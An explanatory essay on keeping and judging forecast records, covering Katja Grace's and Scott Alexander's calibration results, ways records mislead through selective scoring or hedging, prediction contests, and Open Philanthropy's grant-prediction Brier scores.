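People can ask about much more in private than in public. Fatebook suggests writing down each day whether you want to leave your job, and predicting whether you will choose "leave" on more than 30 days in the next two months. Few people would want their employer to see that. The researcher Katja Grace has recorded predictions about whether a friend would seem sad (60%, false) and whether someone would accept a trial if she offered it (65%, true). These are the judgments people most need to make well, and publishing them could hurt someone or change the outcome.

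A record shared within a team is between a private record and a public one. *Forecast your 2024 with Fatebook* suggests that colleagues forecast the same questions about the coming year and discuss them in Slack. This would show whether they expect the same things, but a junior employee may not want to give the boss's favourite project a 20% chance. Grace compromised differently by keeping her predictions in a private spreadsheet and publishing the overall results, with a selection of examples that left out names.

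### Predicting your own behaviour

Over four years, Grace collected 1,000 predictions whose outcomes she knew. She grouped them by credence into 11 buckets and compared each bucket's hit rate with the credences she had given. For the 630 predictions that were mostly not about her own behaviour, the average error was 2.95 percentage points. She gave 80 such predictions credences of around 70%, which meant 54.88 should come true, and 55 did. Her accuracy surprised her, because choosing a credence had felt like "pulling a number out of thin air".

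When she added the 370 predictions about her own behaviour, the average error rose to 6.25 points. The error for those 370 alone must have been much higher, since the other 630 predictions lowered the average. If both sets were spread across the buckets in the same proportions, the error for her own behaviour was at least 12 points. She generally overestimated how likely she was to do things, and she hardly ever did the things she gave a 40% chance.

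It seems odd that people should be worse at predicting their own actions, which they control. Optimism is probably part of the reason, since many of these predictions were work goals, which people hope to meet. People also excuse their failures. Gwern compares saying you would have finished on time if you hadn't procrastinated to predicting you won't fall off a cliff, falling off, and blaming the cliff. The prediction should already have allowed for procrastination.

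Personal predictions also tend to fail together. Suppose you list 40 tasks for the week and your credences imply that about 33 will get done. If you fall ill on Monday night, you might finish five. You would then look badly overconfident because one piece of bad luck was counted many times.

Writing down a prediction can also change what you do. If you give yourself a 40% chance of going to the gym, staying at home will make you look like a better forecaster. Suppose that every ten points below 50% you write down makes you five points less likely to go. If your chance was 40% before you wrote anything, you can't honestly write 40%, because that would lower it to 35%. Only 30% would still be accurate once written. Grace tries to find such a number for her own predictions, but doubts that this effect explains her results, because it should also have made her lowest credences inaccurate, and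 they were fairly accurate.

Some people deliberately use predictions to motivate themselves. One Fatebook user writes down a high probability of finishing a piece of work by the end of the day, then usually finishes it to protect their score. This may help them get work done, but the probability is no longer just a forecast. Similarly, someone might bet $100 at even odds that they will lose ten pounds in a month because the bet raises their chance of success from 10% to 40%, even though they still expect to lose the money. If you want to know what you would have done anyway, you can hide your predictions from yourself until it is time to judge them.

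### How a record goes wrong

A prediction record can look good because of what its owner left out. Suppose you make 20 predictions at 80% and 14 come true, or 70%. If you never get round to judging three of the failures, your record shows 14 out of 17, or 82%. This can happen without dishonesty, since a success is often more memorable than something that didn't happen. Fatebook's reminders help, but you can still mark an awkward failure "ambiguous", which is easier if the prediction was vaguely worded.

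Choosing easy questions can also hide poor calibration. If only 12 of your 20 predictions at 80% came true, you could add 20 near-certain predictions, such as that you will eat lunch tomorrow, and call those 80% likely too. If all 20 come true, your record is 32 out of 40, exactly 80%, even though you were overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second. Paying Beeminder to make you record more predictions could make this worse, because easy ones are the quickest to write.

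Across 47,548 forecasts on PredictionBook, those made more than five years ahead did better than those made less than a year ahead. Their average Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between forecast and outcome, were 0.140 and 0.162, and lower is better. The difference probably reflects the choice of questions rather than the distant future being easier to predict.

But a perfectly calibrated person giving the same probabilities would have scored 0.118 on the long-range forecasts and 0.138 on the others. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from people giving more extreme probabilities to long-range questions, most likely because those questions were easier. Many were about whether some striking event would happen, and usually it didn't. On any one question, forecasts tended to improve as the date came closer. The long-range forecasters had better scores, but they overestimated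 how often things would happen by more than the short-range forecasters did.

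## Scoring a record and judging what it shows

For every year from 2014 to 2021, Scott Alexander published a list of predictions with a credence for each, and scored it when the year ended. The 2021 list had 108 predictions, ranging from the Tokyo Olympics taking place on schedule (70%, true) to Alexander meditating on at least 15 days in the last three months of the year (60%, false).

Before scoring, Alexander drops any prediction he can't call true or false, which left 103 for 2021. He then turns every prediction below 50% into its opposite, so a 10% chance that his novel comes out becomes a 90% chance that it doesn't. He groups the predictions by credence and compares each group's credence with the share he got right. The table combines two posts from his blog Astral Codex Ten, *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

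| Credence stated | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 60% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| 70% | 15 of 21 (71%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| 80% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| 90% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 95% or more | too few to count | 8 of 8 (100%) |

Credences that aren't round numbers need wider buckets. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten planned to group all predictions from 20% to 30% and add up their credences. Three predictions at 20%, four at 24% and five at 30% come to 3.06, so about three of the twelve should come true.

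Restating low predictions as high ones, so that "10% likely to happen" becomes "90% likely not to happen", puts more predictions in each bucket, but it can hide a bias. Suppose you overestimate how often things happen, so that events you call 90% likely happen 80% of the time and events you call 10% likely never happen. Your 10% predictions then become 90% predictions that are always right. If you made equal numbers of each, the combined bucket is right exactly 90% of the time and you look perfectly calibrated. Katja Grace avoided this problem by keeping her low buckets separate.

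In 2020, for the first time, Alexander was overconfident in every bucket except 70%. He traced most of the errors to two mistakes. He expected Covid lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he didn't foresee a dispute with the New York Times and its aftermath. He also learned that he overestimated how long his friends' relationships would last, though not his own, and that he was bad at predicting what he would buy. In 2021 he was very slightly underconfident except at 60%. He saw no consistent pattern in the errors and decided not to change much.

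That was probably wise. Over the two years, 19 of the 38 predictions he gave a 60% chance came true, and a perfectly calibrated person would do at least that badly about one time in seven.

### Luck, wording and strange years

A bucket of ten predictions gives very little information. Someone who is calibrated at 90% will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, and look overconfident. If someone says 90% but is right only 80% of the time, they will get nine or ten right in 38% of such buckets and see no sign of a problem. Even with 100 predictions at 90%, a calibrated person's hit rate can easily fall between 84% and 96%.

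The score on 50% predictions depends on how they are worded, and making more predictions won't fix this. Alexander got two out of nine right in 2020, but "Trump is re-elected: 50%" means the same as "Trump is not re-elected: 50%", and if he had worded all nine the other way round, he would have got seven right. This problem doesn't arise at 60%, because reversing the wording changes the probability to 40%. In the post on his 2019 results, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) reproduced, Alexander asked readers not to complain that 50% predictions are meaningless. He said he knew they were, but some things really did seem to him a toss-up.

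The 50% bucket could be informative if Alexander always worded such predictions by the same rule, for example as a change from the status quo. A low hit rate would then suggest that he expected too much change. Without such a rule, it is better to leave the bucket out. Alexander put his overconfidence in 2020 at about ten percentage points, which matches the table only if it includes the 50% bucket. Without that bucket, his credences implied 59 correct predictions out of 78 and he got 53, a gap of just under eight points.

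If those 78 predictions had been independent, a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly about one year in 15. They weren't, because a single mistaken belief about lockdowns could make predictions about travel, work and Dungeons & Dragons wrong. A hundred predictions that depend on the same few events provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

Alexander wondered whether the strangeness of 2020 excused his overconfidence that year. If most years are normal, a few are very strange, and nobody can tell in advance which are which, a well-calibrated person should look slightly underconfident in the normal years and badly overconfident in the strange ones. He had been four points underconfident in 2019, a fairly normal year. Errors the size of those he made in 2019 and 2020 would cancel out if two years in every seven were as strange as 2020. The argument is sound, but eight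 lists are far too few to show how often such years come, and a forecaster could excuse any bad year by calling it strange.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader who publishes his own odds for the predictions on Alexander's lists, had a similar failure in 2021 because of Covid. In April he gave a 60% chance that some new variant would make up more than a quarter of cases, but also a 70% chance that American cases would be below 10,000 a day by December. Delta and Omicron then made many of his forecasts wrong at once. He concluded that his probabilities for new variants had been reasonable, but he hadn't thought through what they implied for his other forecasts.

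### How a calibration score rewards hedging

Even someone who judges every prediction fairly can improve a calibration score by misreporting their beliefs, as the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985. He granted that a forecaster may expect honest credences to match the frequencies in the long run, but over any short run, a forecaster who wants the best calibration score can have reason to state numbers they don't believe.

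Suppose one of five candidates will win a nomination, and you think the favourite has a 60% chance and the others 10% each. If you predict this and the favourite wins, your 60% bucket has a hit rate of 100% and your 10% bucket has a hit rate of zero, so neither matches its stated probability. If you instead give all five a 20% chance, exactly one in five of your predictions will come true, whoever wins. You guarantee perfect calibration by ignoring what you know about the favourite.

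*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents a measure without this flaw, called ATB, under which honest reporting gives the best expected result. The paper derives ATB from a general recipe that relies on the variances of independent events adding up. The outcomes for the five candidates aren't independent, since one can win only if the others lose, and Alexander's predictions for 2020 weren't independent either. For someone with a spreadsheet, the simpler remedy is to use a proper scoring rule alongside the calibration table.

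Mowshowitz found something close to the five-candidate trick in Alexander's list for 2019. Alexander had given Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Kamala Harris and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic field at the end of the year. Mowshowitz thought the four were obviously not equally likely to lead. But one of them did, so 25% of the four predictions came true and the calibration looked fine.

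### Does calibration matter much?

Mowshowitz thinks every forecaster should be well calibrated, but that calibration is a small part of predicting well. He mainly objects that people who write their own questions can make them as easy as they like. He would rather examine the reasoning behind each prediction, or compare the prediction with a market price where there is one.

His review of the 2019 list shows that a calibration table can miss implausible combinations of predictions. Alexander had given a 90% chance that Donald Trump would still be president at the end of the year, but only a 70% chance that Trump would be leading in the markets for the Republican nomination. Together, these numbers implied that Trump was at least twice as likely to be in office without leading as to have left office. Mowshowitz thought this made little sense for a president with no serious challenger. Both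 predictions came true, so a calibration table counts them as two correct answers.

For forecasters who want a harder test, Mowshowitz suggests two rounds of betting. You bet against the market at its price, and then the market bets against you at yours. Anyone can spot an occasional bad price, but in the second round you also lose money on all the prices you got wrong. He expects almost everyone to lose.

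Alexander replied in the comments. He agreed with most of the criticism, but said he wasn't trying to beat the market, and that for most purposes people can just accept the market's price. He cares most about predictions that have no market, such as whether he would be happier if he quit his job, and calibration is one of the few checks that work on those. He also doubted that anyone could grade old reasoning fairly once they knew the outcome. When he agreed with Mowshowitz's corrections, he couldn't tell whether he had learned something or they now just shared the same hindsight.

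Both are right about different predictions. Nobody else can set odds on whether Alexander will enjoy a new job, so his own record is the best evidence available. For elections and share prices, other people's forecasts are easy to find, and a record that ignores them leaves out the most useful comparison. LessWrong user Simon M made that comparison for 2021 and found that Mowshowitz beat Alexander and the prediction markets beat them both. Astral Codex Ten notes that Mowshowitz had the advantage of seeing Alexander's numbers first.

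### Giving everyone the same questions

Forecasters in a contest can't choose easy questions. For 2022, Alexander and the statisticians Sam Marks and Eric Neyman asked 508 people for probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and allowed no more than five minutes of research on each. They used a logarithmic score in which lower is better. A person who answered 50% to every question would have scored 40.2, and the winner scored 25.7.

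According to Astral Codex Ten, 11% of the entrants scored worse than they would have by admitting complete ignorance. The median "superforecaster", someone with outstanding results in earlier tournaments, beat 84% of the other entrants, as did a simple average of everyone's answers. Prediction markets beat 506 of the 508 entrants, though traders could spend as long as they liked on research. LessWrong users did no better than other people, which disappointed Alexander, who came in the 54th percentile.

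A year later he was in the 88th percentile, in a field that had grown to about 3,300. The jump suggests that one year's questions are too few to measure a person's skill precisely. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* has better evidence on the role of luck. Five of the 15 top scorers from 2022 entered again, and they averaged the 88th percentile. Alexander concluded that a typical winner has roughly 90th-percentile skill and needs luck to finish at the top. In the same year, someone who answered 50% to all fifty questions would have scored very slightly better than someone who got the average score on each.

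Prizes and leaderboards tempt forecasters to exaggerate, whereas a calibration score tempts them to hedge. Even a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent the exaggeration, because a contestant who cares only about winning should take risks. The 2022 winner, Ryan Kupyn, thought people were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion. He therefore also gave more extreme answers on inflation and asset prices than he otherwise would have, since "last place was no worse than second". Another entrant, Zach Stein-Perlman, used his pseudonym to announce that he was being overconfident on purpose, and came eighth. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the EA Forum, argues more generally that counting someone's best finishes rewards overconfidence, because overconfidence can amplify good luck over a short run.

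Repeated success is harder to put down to luck. Peter Wildeford, who runs research organizations close to effective altruism, came 20th in 2022. In 2023 he came 65th among those who answered without seeing other people's forecasts. He came first of 2,975 in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. AI systems came ninth and eleventh that year.

The contest has run since 2024 on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts and that outscored all but a handful of entrants in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* announced a $10,000 prize fund. Readers suggested questions, and bots may enter. Only the forecasts standing on 17 January count towards the prizes, so entrants can't improve their chances by updating later as news comes in. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of bots in Metaculus's separate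 matches between the two.

### Open Philanthropy's grant predictions

An organisation can't hold a contest on most of the questions that matter to it, because only its own staff know enough to answer them. When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that the staff had made 2,850 predictions by 16 March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were due, they had judged 743 true or false.

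The organisation was reasonably well calibrated overall, but events that staff called more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Staff made only eight such predictions, so "slightly more than half" presumably means five. A calibrated person who says 95% would get five or fewer of eight right less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation unless several predictions failed for the same reason. But eight predictions are too few to show how large the problem is. Prieto's method, which starts by treating every hit rate as equally likely, gives a plausible range of about 35% to 83% for the true rate.

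The other buckets also suggest overconfidence. Predictions averaging 6% came true 12% of the time, and those at 70–80% came true a little under 70% of the time. Each gap might be due to chance, but as a reader noted, small signs of overconfidence in several buckets are stronger evidence together. The slope of a straight line fitted to the ten points of the calibration curve had a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to just under 1. A slope of 1 would be perfect, and a lower slope means the stated probabilities were too extreme.

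Prieto also gives a Brier score, which measures calibration and resolution together. For each prediction, take the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a prediction at 80% adds 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time gives an average of 0.25. Unlike a calibration score, the Brier score penalizes the trick of giving each of the five candidates a 20% chance. A forecaster who does this gets an average of 0.16, while the honest forecaster expects 0.12.

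The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared gap between a bucket's average credence and its hit rate, averaged over all the predictions. Resolution is the squared gap between a bucket's hit rate and the overall share of predictions that came true, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is that overall share, and it is largest when half the predictions come true.

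Open Philanthropy's Brier score was 0.217. About 51% of its predictions came true, so the base-rate uncertainty was 0.25, and Prieto puts the resolution at 0.037. That leaves about 0.004 for miscalibration:

0.217 ≈ 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.25

A miscalibration of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points between what staff predicted and what happened. Removing it completely would have improved their score only to 0.213. The resolution was low compared with the maximum of 0.25. Sorting the predictions into two equal piles, one in which 71% came true and one in which 32% did, would give the same resolution. That is useful information about a grant, but it leaves most of the uncertainty about the outcome.

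Muehlhauser blames the low resolution on a lack of research, since staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto doubts that spending much longer on them would be worthwhile, given the staff's other work. The questions may also have been hard. If a grant's chance of success is close to 50%, nobody can achieve much resolution, and without other people's forecasts on the same grants, there is no way to tell whether the questions were hard or the forecasters were poor.

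Miscalibration is easier to repair, as Yudkowsky's "million to one" example showed. Some developers of AI forecasters use a formula called Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a system's probabilities to fit its past results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one case in which this improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934 without adding any information about particular questions.

At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually also judged whether it came true, so the figures depend on that person's judgement. Prieto warns that staff may unconsciously pick easy events or settle doubtful cases in their own favour. Some predictions leave plenty of room for generous judging, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think a group's work "very good" after two years. Others are about what the staff will do, including an 80% chance that they will want to renew a grant.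 Settling two doubtful cases generously in a bucket of 40 predictions would raise its hit rate by five percentage points, nearly as much as the typical error.

The missing verdicts could matter more. Staff had marked 115 of the predictions that were due "not assessed", and another 487 were overdue, many because staff don't judge a grant's predictions until it comes up for renewal. These grants may well have gone better than the rest, so the 743 judged predictions are not a random sample. Outside judges would be less biased, but the predictions are often so detailed that only the person who investigated the grant knows what happened.
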